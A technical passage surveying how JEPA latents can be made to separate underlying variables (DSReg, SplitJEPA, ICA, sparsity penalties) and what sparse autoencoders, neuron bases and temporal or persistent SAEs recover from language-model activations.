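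Scientists rarely know how many variables a system has, so the paper also tests latents of the wrong size. When the system had eight variables and the latent had only $M < 8$ coordinates, the encoder encoded $M$ of the variables well and the others poorly. When the latent had more coordinates than the system had variables, the outcome depended on how the observations mixed the variables. In the eight-variable system, the extra coordinates collapsed under one kind of mixing, although some runs with 32 or 64 coordinates lost a variable. In the spiral, which has two variables, the extra coordinates encoded nonlinear functions of those two.

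In both cases, the team could read off the right number without knowing the truth. If $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix, the *participation ratio*

$$\frac{(\sum_i s_i)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

measures how many dimensions the latents fill. It equalled $M$ as long as $M$ didn't exceed the true number of variables, and fell below $M$ as soon as it did. A researcher could therefore add coordinates until the ratio stops keeping up. This is a promising test, but it comes from worlds in which every variable changes equally fast. In Pong, a latent with 192 coordinates lost the ball despite having far more room than the game's variables needed.

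Most JEPAs also have a predictor, which the theorem does not cover. With eight variables, adding a linear or nonlinear predictor hardly changed the result (98.7 and 98.8 per cent, compared with 98.9 without one). However, Klindt and colleagues warn that a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted latent without increasing the loss.

On real photographs the true variables are unknown, so the team used nine properties that people had annotated. Linear probes on LeJEPA averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. DINO, trained on the same images, averaged 58.9. The comparison isn't quite even, because reducing every model to 64 dimensions removed more information from DINO than from LeJEPA. The probes also test only whether a property can be read linearly from the latents, so rotating the latents would leave all these scores the same.

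### When the variables change at different speeds

The least plausible assumption is that all the variables share one $r$. Klindt and colleagues call equal speeds necessary, but by the earlier rule for duplicates, it is enough for the fastest variable's correlation to exceed the square of the slowest variable's. Even this weaker condition will almost certainly fail on a street corner, where daylight changes over minutes and people move within a second.

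Within the permitted range, different speeds are helpful. Let position have a correlation of 0.9 and colour one of 0.85. The total loss is still the same for the pure coordinates and for the mixtures $a$ and $b$:

$$2(1-0.9) + 2(1-0.85) = 0.5 = 2(1-0.875) + 2(1-0.875).$$

So the training objective still does not favour separating the variables, but they can now be separated after training. The present position does not help predict the next colour, whereas the present value of $b$ has a correlation of $(0.9-0.85)/2 = 0.025$ with the next value of $a$. A researcher can rotate the latents until all such cross-correlations vanish, which recovers position and colour up to order and sign. Slow feature analysis with linear functions does this.

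The method needs enough data to distinguish 0.025 from zero, and it doesn't work for variables that change equally fast. Those require another source of information.

### Looking at which pixels respond

When the variables are Gaussian and share one $r$, no test on the latents can detect a rotation. The latents have equal variance in every direction, so rotating them changes neither their distribution nor the joint distribution of successive latents. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines which parts of the observations respond to each coordinate.

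They call the set of measured values, such as pixels, that a variable affects its *dependency footprint*. Suppose a traffic light affects 3 pixels and the daylight affects 5, including those 3. If each has its own coordinate, there are $3 + 5 = 8$ dependencies between coordinates and pixels. If we mix them, each coordinate generally affects all 5 pixels, which makes 10 dependencies, so the unmixed version is the sparsest.

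Counting fails if both variables affect the same 5 pixels, because the total is 10 either way. The paper's main condition, *Structural Diversity*, is therefore that no two variables have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, or one may contain another, as with the light and the daylight. Earlier theorems based on sparsity excluded some of these cases.

A second condition rules out coincidental cancellations. For example, suppose one pixel has brightness $p$ and another $p + c$. In terms of the mixtures, these are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,a$. Both descriptions have three dependencies, so we can't distinguish them by counting. This happens because the pixels depend purely linearly on the variables. When Zheng and colleagues blended linear with nonlinear dependence, a nonlinear share of about 10 per cent was enough for good recovery.

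Given both conditions and a latent of the form $Qv$, they prove that any rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable up to order and sign. Their method, DSReg, approximates this search after training is over:

1. Freeze the encoder and whiten its latents.
2. Choose some observations as anchors, and find each anchor's nearest neighbours in latent space.
3. Around each anchor, fit a linear regression that predicts differences in the observations from differences in the latents. The resulting matrix $B_a$ estimates how strongly each measured value responds to each coordinate near anchor $a$.
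4. Find the rotation $R$ that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $B_a R^\top$, averaged over the anchors.

The last step uses absolute values because an exact count is hard to minimise. The regressions replace a trained decoder. They reintroduce pixels, but only to choose a rotation, so they can't change what the encoder retains.

The score is the average absolute correlation between each coordinate and the variable it is paired with, under the best one-to-one pairing. A score of 1 means that every variable has its own coordinate. The image results in the table come from encoders trained on pixels, with Gaussian variables. 3DShapes is a standard set of rendered scenes of an object in a room, with six variables such as floor colour and object size.

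| Images | LeJEPA | LeJEPA with DSReg | Variance a linear probe explains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured regions of varying intensity | 0.625 | 0.958 | 92 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 | 92 |
| 3DShapes | 0.640 | 0.921 | 86 |

The last column is the same with and without DSReg because rotation preserves information. LeJEPA's scores are close to what chance would give. In a separate test on perfectly linear latents, LeJEPA scored 0.65 and a random rotation scored 0.64. Three standard methods for finding a good rotation from the latents alone did no better, as the symmetry of the Gaussian implies. DSReg scored 0.90.

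On 3DShapes, Zheng and colleagues also trained a β-VAE, an autoencoder with a penalty meant to separate variables. It scored 0.272, though they hadn't tuned the penalty for this dataset. It did worst on the object's size, shape and orientation, which change few pixels. DSReg recovered these as well as the colours of the walls and floor.

Isolated coordinates also require much less labelling. Another test used a handful of labelled images to choose one coordinate per variable and fit a line to it. Before the rotation, this method did worse on the coloured regions than always guessing the average, but afterwards it explained 88 per cent of the variance.

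Variables with identical footprints seem quite common in ordinary video, although the team suggests they may not occur in the real world. If a ball can roll anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, so their footprints are identical. The lanes in the second set of images avoid this problem by design. On dSprites, where a single shape moves in both directions, DSReg scored only about 0.60. The team attributes this to the encoder, because a linear probe could explain only 53 per cent of the variance, but the theorem may not apply to these images at all.

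Whether the rotation matters depends on how the latents are used. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner gets the same plan from $Qv$ as from $v$ if its costs depend only on distances, such as the distance to a goal. DSReg is therefore useful to a researcher who wants to examine coordinates one at a time, but not for this kind of planning.

### Pairs that share some of their variables

Another source of information is pairs of observations in which some variables have the same value. For example, a camera might record one arrangement of objects twice under different lighting. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to divide the latent into one block for the shared variables and another for those that vary.

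The argument starts from a latent that equals the true variables up to a rotation, and requires its first block to be the same for both observations in every pair. Let $A$ be the part of the rotation that mixes the varying variables into this block. The block then differs between the two observations by $A\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the varying variables, so $A\,\Delta = 0$ for every pair. If the changes together span all directions, $A$ must be zero. Because the whole matrix is a rotation, the part that mixes the unchanged variables into the other block must then be zero too.

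The pairs must vary enough for this to work. If the lights dim by a fixed amount whenever the camera moves, some combination of brightness and camera position never changes, and the method will treat that combination as shared.

On artificial data, leakage into the shared block fell from 0.329 with LeJEPA to 0.003 with SplitJEPA. With randomly shuffled pairs, it rose to 1.06. LeJEPA's leakage was modest, since a linear probe on its block explained 96 per cent of the variance in the shared variables, compared with 99.8 per cent for SplitJEPA.

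Hua and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to push a cube, then moved the camera. The robot succeeded in 71.5 per cent of attempts when it used SplitJEPA's shared block and in 25.0 per cent when it used LeJEPA. Separating the blocks doesn't fully explain this gain, because the robot did about as well (75.3 per cent) when it used both blocks.

The variables within each block can still be mixed, so position and colour would remain entangled if both were shared. The division also requires knowing which observations belong together. This is a weaker requirement than having labels, and experimenters can often meet it by changing the lighting themselves.

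### Variables that aren't Gaussian

Methods for isolating variables without reconstruction predate JEPAs. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. Its classical linear form works only if at most one source is Gaussian, because it relies on mixtures being more Gaussian than their sources. For example, suppose two independent traffic lights each take the value $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ is zero half the time and $\pm 1.41$ otherwise, which is closer to a bell curve than either light alone. Linear ICA recovers the lights by finding the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

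Nonlinear versions need more information. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) uses *non-stationarity*, meaning that the variables' statistics change over time. The method trains a network to tell which stretch of a recording an observation comes from. If crowding varies most at rush hour and daylight varies most on cloudy afternoons, these differences help separate the two. A second method, from 2017, trains a network to distinguish real sequences from shuffled ones and relies on non-Gaussian dependence over time.

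*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result with negative pairs. Its method can isolate variables if the changes between paired observations favour certain directions. Suppose either the position or the colour changes from one frame to the next, but rarely both. The changes then lie mostly along the axes in a plot of $p$ against $c$, and along the diagonals in a plot of $a$ against $b$.

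Earlier methods also worked without a decoder. DSReg is therefore new in isolating variables when neither the distribution nor its changes over time offer such a clue. LeJEPA makes poor use of these clues when they exist, because SIGReg is unaffected by rotations of the latents and pushes them towards a Gaussian, the one distribution for which ICA cannot separate the variables.

A simple alternative is to add a sparsity penalty to the JEPA loss, as *SparseJEPA* (2025) does. Whether such a penalty separates variables depends on their distribution. Consider the sum of the absolute values of two latent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

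| Two independent variables | Average penalty, separate | Average penalty, mixed as sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Zero nine times in ten, otherwise $\pm 3.16$ | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The penalty separates variables that are usually zero, such as the movements of two pedestrians who are rarely in the picture. It makes no difference for Gaussian variables. For two traffic lights that are each green half the time, it favours coordinates that mix the two.

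*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) changes the target distribution instead. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the latents must follow a distribution with no negative values and many exact zeros. Rotating such a latent generally produces negative values and removes zeros, so the safeguard is no longer invariant to rotation. The method still depends on the variables themselves being mostly zero, which is plausible for the presence of rare objects but much less so for the position of a ball.

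## What do sparse autoencoders select by reconstructing activations?

The sparsity penalty that can separate two rarely seen pedestrians also separates the features of an SAE. But an SAE must also reconstruct a frozen network's activations, and this requirement largely determines which directions get a dictionary feature.

### Size and frequency

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and, when active, moves the activation by a distance $a$ along its own direction. If that direction is perpendicular to the others, leaving the feature out of the dictionary adds $pa^2$ to the mean squared error.

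Take two features that are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, one with size 10 and the other with size 1. They contribute

$$0.1\times 10^2 = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times 1^2 = 0.1$$

to the mean squared activation. A dictionary without the smaller feature misses only about 1 per cent of the total, even if that feature decides whether the model answers "yes" or "no". A feature of size 10 that is active on one token in a thousand also contributes 0.1. A JEPA's encoder could simply scale up the smaller feature, but an SAE can't, because its target is frozen.

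The sparsity penalty makes the imbalance worse. With the standard loss, including an isolated feature of size $a$ lowers the loss by $(a-\mu/2)^2$ on each token where it is active, where $\mu$ is the weight on the penalty. At $\mu=1$ the reduction is 90.25 for the larger feature and 0.25 for the smaller, so the ratio rises from 100 to 361. At $\mu=2$ including the smaller feature no longer lowers the loss. Many recent SAEs set a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in $z$ instead of using a penalty. A *TopK* SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it drops a small feature whenever $k$ larger ones are active.

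Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The most common features were active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is roughly what we would expect from $pa^2$, since the most frequent tenth of the features account for about 63 per cent of all feature activity in this design.

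Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, recovered 3 out of 3,200 but explained about 67 per cent of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

### Splitting and absorption

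Sparsity also affects how an SAE divides a variable among its features. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates *feature absorption* with a general feature that responds to female names such as "Mary", "Jane" and "Lily". If the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", the general feature may stop responding to that name and come to mean "female name except Lily".

To see why it happens, let $u$ be the direction for female names and $w$ a perpendicular direction for "Lily", both of length 1. The activation on "Lily" is $u+w$.

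- With dictionary directions $u$ and $w$, both features are active with value 1, so the penalty $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is 2.
- With dictionary directions $u$ and $(u+w)/\sqrt2$, the "Lily" feature reconstructs the activation alone with value $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is 1.41.

The reconstruction is perfect either way, and other female names still activate $u$. The penalty therefore favors absorption, as does a limit on the number of active features. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) proves a similar preference for both kinds of sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives its own version of the proof, but notes that the proof only compares dictionaries within one narrow family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. This survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. The measurements use a supervised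 probe to determine when the general feature should activate, and the probe may not match how the model represents the concept.

In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace a general one altogether. A large dictionary may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the missing category may be what matters for the model's behaviour. The narrow features usually overlap little. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that overlapping features would be active on the same tokens, which would make the code less sparse.

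Some variables don't fit on one direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a sparse autoencoder must split a variable to reconstruct it with low error if the variable fills more dimensions than the number of features that can be active together. Suppose a network represents the angle of a wheel as a point on a circle. If only one feature can be active at a time, the autoencoder needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the squared error below 1 per cent at every angle. If two can be active together, three directions are enough to reconstruct every angle exactly.

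Sparsity thus makes an SAE favor some directions over their rotations, which the JEPA losses don't do. But these directions don't necessarily match the variables one to one. Feature splitting may be why Mueller and colleagues' probes kept improving until they used about ten SAE features for a single variable.

### When one direction dominates

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of their activations. These *massive activations* help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention almost regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. In those layers, the direction of greatest variance accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the total variance.

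One study ranked each SAE's features by importance, measured by how much the language model's prediction error rose when a feature was set to zero. It then looked for a feature with nearly the same direction in a second SAE, trained on the same data from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. One would expect the most important features to match more often, because the model and the data should constrain them most.

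Let $v$ be the dominant direction, and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. One feature along $v$ can reconstruct a signal of size $a$, but so can two features that each point partly along $v$:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}.$$

TopK limits the number of active features but not their size, so both solutions are equally good if the limit allows enough active features. Since $u$ can be anything, each training run finds a different set of features. Setting one of the two features to zero leaves an unwanted component along $u$, which disturbs the model even if $u$ has nothing to do with the text. In four of the models, removing only the components perpendicular to $v$ did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole features.

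The two-feature solution has an $\lVert z\rVert_1$ of $\sqrt2\,a$, compared with $a$ for the single feature, so a penalty on size should favour the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAE, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 per cent. The penalty made the solution reproducible but did not reduce it to one feature, since the number of features partly aligned with $v$ rose from 65 to 1,307.

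The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of success, the fraction of variance explained. If that direction holds a share $s$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside it is about $1/(1-s)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On DINOv2, a self-supervised image network, the figures were 98.7 and 34.3 per cent.

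To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Reconstruction of the remaining variance improved in every model, by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 5 per cent elsewhere. The extra capacity probably came from tokens with massive activations, on which about 63 of the 64 active features had been partly aligned with the dominant direction. But many features still depend on the random start. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68 per cent had a match after the correction.

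### What stays readable after compression

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, changes the loss so that it scores what a linear probe can still read. Let the rows of $X$ be the activations of $n$ tokens and the rows of $\hat X$ their reconstructions. The matrix

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

turns any list of target values, such as a label for each token, into the predictions of the best regularised linear probe on $X$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation. The squared difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat X}$ therefore measures how much the reconstruction changes the predictions of refitted probes, over all possible targets at once. Deshpande adds this difference to the ordinary reconstruction error.

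In a simplified case without sparsity, leaving out a direction with mean squared activation $s$ adds $s$ to the ordinary loss and $\big(s/(s+\lambda)\big)^2$ to the new term. With $\lambda=0.1$, the new term increases by 0.98 for a direction with $s=10$ and by 0.25 for one with $s=0.1$, so the ratio between the two increases falls from 100 under the ordinary loss to about 4. Leaving out the larger direction still adds more, so if there is room for only one, keeping the larger one minimizes both losses. To change the order, the researcher has to give certain targets extra weight. On artificial data in which weak features carried information about the important targets, such a weighting reduced the median change in the probes' predictions by 25 per cent.

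Deshpande also trained three matched pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 without favouring any target. Compared with the ordinary loss, the new loss reduced the average change in the probes' predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent with practically the same reconstruction error and sparsity, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well but preserve different information.

The new loss made information easier to read from the whole reconstruction, but it didn't bring all the other properties one might want. When Deshpande replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions, the model's outputs on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original with the new loss, but its accuracy at choosing the right name to complete a sentence was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. In a pair of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five dictionary features did slightly worse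 with the new loss, so the information was no more isolated in a few features.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

Peng and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2025 that compared SAEs with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE features did not outperform one trained directly on the language model's activations, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four baselines detected them better than the SAE did. Asking the model to include a concept in its answer also worked better than raising the value of an SAE feature. Peng and colleagues note that worse detection is unsurprising, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

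Later SAEs have not clearly changed this. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat earlier ones on the benchmark SAEBench but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also notes that SAE probes that combine information from a whole text lost much of their apparent advantage once the baselines could do the same.

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, which these comparisons don't test. A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more relevant to that use. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Its features were almost as easy to describe as those of a fully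 trained SAE. Given a short description of a feature, a language model predicted which texts activate it with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

This is a weaker result than "random features are just as good", because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has 36 per cent of its squared length free to adapt. When the decoder directions were frozen, the explained variance of one kind of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and its score on a test of whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing others fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The experiment does show that a clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the network relies on that feature's direction, because among tens of thousands of features, some will track a recognisable concept by chance.

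### Can explicit penalties replace the decoder?

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, argues that the main function of an SAE's decoder is to prevent dead and duplicate features. If a feature never activates, inputs that need it have a high reconstruction error, and the resulting gradient revives it. If two features are copies, the sparsity penalty suppresses one of them, because the copy doesn't improve the reconstruction. (The argument about copies is shaky. Two identical features with half the value each have the same $\lVert z\rVert_1$ as one feature with the full value.)

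Oursland therefore removes the decoder and trains a single-layer encoder with outputs $d_1,\dots,d_K$ on

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \sum_j \log \operatorname{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lVert \operatorname{Corr}(d) - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The outputs can't be negative, and Oursland interprets each one as the distance between the input and a learned prototype. The first term is low when at least some prototype is close. The other two terms penalise low variance and correlation, much as VICReg does. Oursland tested the parts on images of handwritten digits, with 64 outputs:

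| Terms in the loss | Dead outputs | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype term | 64 | not measured |
| Prototype and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Prototype, variance and correlation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and correlation | 0 | 28 |

In this model, the variance and correlation terms prevent dead and duplicate outputs. A linear probe recognised the digits more accurately from the decoder-free outputs (93.4 per cent) than from the features of an SAE of the same size (90.3 per cent). But Oursland hadn't tuned the SAE, and its features gave lower accuracy than the raw pixels (about 92 per cent).

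There is less evidence that the outputs specialise. Oursland describes them as sparse because only 17 of the 64 are above zero for a typical image. But if the outputs are distances, zero means a close match, so a typical image closely matches about 47 prototypes. The paper also uses entropy to measure how evenly the prototypes share an image, and its value of 3.85 corresponds to an even split among $e^{3.85}\approx 47$ prototypes. Without the prototype term, the entropy fell to 1.99, equivalent to about 7 prototypes.

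The larger difficulty is that a decoder also influences which variation the features represent. Penalties on variance and correlation don't refer to the input, so by themselves, like a JEPA's safeguards, they don't favor any particular content in the representation. They also allow redundant features such as $X$ and $|X|$, which are uncorrelated when $X$ is distributed symmetrically about zero. Oursland's encoder learned prototypes of whole digits rather than a dictionary of parts that add up to the image.

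So the experiment supports the claim that the decoder's protection against collapse can be replaced, but it doesn't show that the decoder has no other important role. The experiment also used far fewer outputs than pixels, whereas SAEs for language models usually have more features than the activation has entries. Oursland notes that the method is untested on language-model activations.

### Predicting a later layer or the output

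A *transcoder* has a different fixed target. It uses the activation $h$ at one layer to construct the activation $h'$ at a later one, so its error is $\lVert h' - Dz\rVert^2$ with $z=e(h)$. Suppose the layers in between amplify the feature that decides "yes" or "no" from size 1 to size 10, and shrink the other feature from 10 to 1. Their contributions to the mean squared activation then swap, so representing the decisive feature reduces the transcoder's error much more than representing the other. Which features a transcoder represents therefore depends on what the network does with them, but only up to the later layer, and the error still weights each feature by its squared size there.

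Another option is to score the effect on the model's final output. Deshpande describes a method that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, which adds the term

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\hat p(y)}$$

to the reconstruction error. Here $p(y)$ is the model's original probability for the next token $y$, and $\hat p(y)$ is its probability when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 with the small feature and 0.5 without it, omitting the feature costs 0.37 on each token where it is active. Omitting the large feature costs nothing under this term if the output doesn't depend on it. Karvonen reported in 2025 that a short final round of training with both losses gives much of the same benefit at lower cost.

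This objective comes closer than the others to selecting features by their effects. But it averages over everything the model outputs, so a feature that is decisive in one rare situation still has little weight. It also doesn't prevent absorption. Both dictionaries for "Lily" reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the model's output is the same with either, and the sparsity penalty again favours the dictionary with the gap.

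### Single neurons as a baseline

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because each neuron in a language model seemed to respond to unrelated things. A common explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to mix them. Several reports from late 2026 argue that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay presents this estimate as preliminary and dependent on how many weak activations one counts and what counts as one job.

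*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related model more formally. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy, however, because random text is rarely related to the neuron's topic.

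*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of input, questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron contributes the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

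Describing each neuron isn't enough to give a short explanation of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons, or about 14,000. The largest needed only 21.5 per cent, but that was about 286,000 neurons.

Neurons are still a useful baseline because they need no extra training or choice of what to reconstruct. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons based on their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

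The same comparison would make sense for a JEPA. Rotating its latent leaves the losses unchanged, but rotating the activations of the neurons inside the encoder would generally change what it computes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A researcher could therefore check whether the encoder's neurons already isolate the variables before training an SAE on the JEPA or searching for a rotation of its latent.

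## What happens when persistence and latent prediction are applied to language models?

A standard SAE treats each token's activation as a separate example, so shuffling the activations within each text wouldn't change its loss. But a topic can last for hundreds of tokens, while a comma lasts for one. Three recent methods use this difference in duration to find features in the activations of a frozen, pretrained language model. Other researchers use latent prediction to train the language model itself, and they test whether the objective produces a good model of text, not whether it finds the variables that an existing model represents.

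### Rewarding features that persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divide an SAE's features into a high-level group, meant for meaning and context, and a low-level group, meant for grammar and wording. The high-level group has 20 per cent of about 16,000 features. Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$, $z_t$ the values of all the features and $z_t^H$ those of the high-level features. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstruction loss is

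$$\lVert h_t - D_H z_t^H\rVert^2 + \lVert h_t - D z_t\rVert^2,$$

where $D_H$ contains the directions of the high-level features. The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the low-level features add what is missing.

A contrastive term then applies only to the high-level group. It is an InfoNCE loss, with cosine similarity in place of distance, computed on pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. Each token's positive example is its neighbour, and its negatives are tokens from the other pairs. The loss is therefore low when the features agree on adjacent tokens and differ between texts. This is latent prediction without a predictor, so it shares the bias of such objectives toward slowly changing features. It rewards encoding a text's topic, but should also reward encoding anything else that stays the same within a text and differs between texts,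 such as its language or formatting.

A JEPA with this bias can drop a fast variable altogether. The Temporal SAE still has to reconstruct a frozen activation, so the contrastive term mostly affects which group a variable ends up in.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On exam questions, they used probes to predict the question's subject (meaning), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (grammar). The Temporal SAE's features predicted subject and question more accurately than those of two standard SAEs, with little or no loss on part of speech. Reconstruction was almost unaffected. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 and 76 per cent for the standard SAEs.

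Variations of the method show what the persistence term improves and what it makes worse. The table gives the percentage-point changes in probe accuracy on Pythia when each probe could use five features.

| Variation | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random nearby token instead of the adjacent one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
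| Penalise differences between adjacent tokens, without negatives | −7 | −10 | +1 |

Stronger persistence improves the representation of context but weakens that of grammar. The last row shows that the features must also differ between texts, so rewarding smoothness alone isn't enough.

The two groups overlap in what they encode. Part of speech was about equally readable from both, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to the reconstruction loss on the high-level group. Persistence also didn't reduce feature absorption, which averaged 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a standard SAE with the same two-level structure.

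The features were also tested on a safety dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. Features for "crime and malicious activities" were more active in the rejected answers, as expected, but so were features for "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". The latter two turned out to reflect length, since rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The standard SAE's top features included "specific bicycle components". The length difference is a small example of what unsupervised features can be used to find without labels.

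To test steering, the team raised the value of one feature at a time and had another language model grade whether the output contained the concept and still made sense. Across 30 concepts, the Temporal SAE offered a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying coherent. Strong steering with a standard SAE often made the model repeat the same token. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the grader used descriptions of each SAE's own features, and some descriptions were narrower than others.

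*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked a Temporal SAE's features while language models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Training on easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Medium-difficulty problems strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning.

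### A timescale for each feature

A Temporal SAE requires the researcher to decide in advance how many features should persist. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each feature $j$ has a sparse activation $a_{j,t}$, as in a standard SAE, and a state that carries over from token to token:

$$u_{j,t} = \kappa_j\,u_{j,t-1} + (1-\kappa_j)\,a_{j,t}.$$

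The decoder reconstructs the language model's activation from the states. The SAE learns each $\kappa_j$, which lies between 0 and 0.999, from the reconstruction loss alone, so training favors persistence only where it improves reconstruction.

Reconstruction favours a long memory when the signal a feature has to reproduce lasts, because the state can then reproduce it without using one of the SAE's 20 or so activations at every token. A long memory increases the error when the signal is brief. Suppose the signal equals 1 at a single token and 0 at all others. The state fades gradually after that token, and later activations can't cancel it because they can't be negative. The lowest possible squared error is $\kappa_j^2$, which is 0.81 at $\kappa_j = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\kappa_j = 0.1$.

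Most of the learned memories are very short. On Pythia-160M, the median $\kappa_j$, the fraction of a feature's state that remains after one token, is about 0.13, and only one feature in twenty exceeds about 0.44. The largest value among the example features that Luo and colleagues list, from Gemma, is 0.918, which halves the state in about eight tokens.

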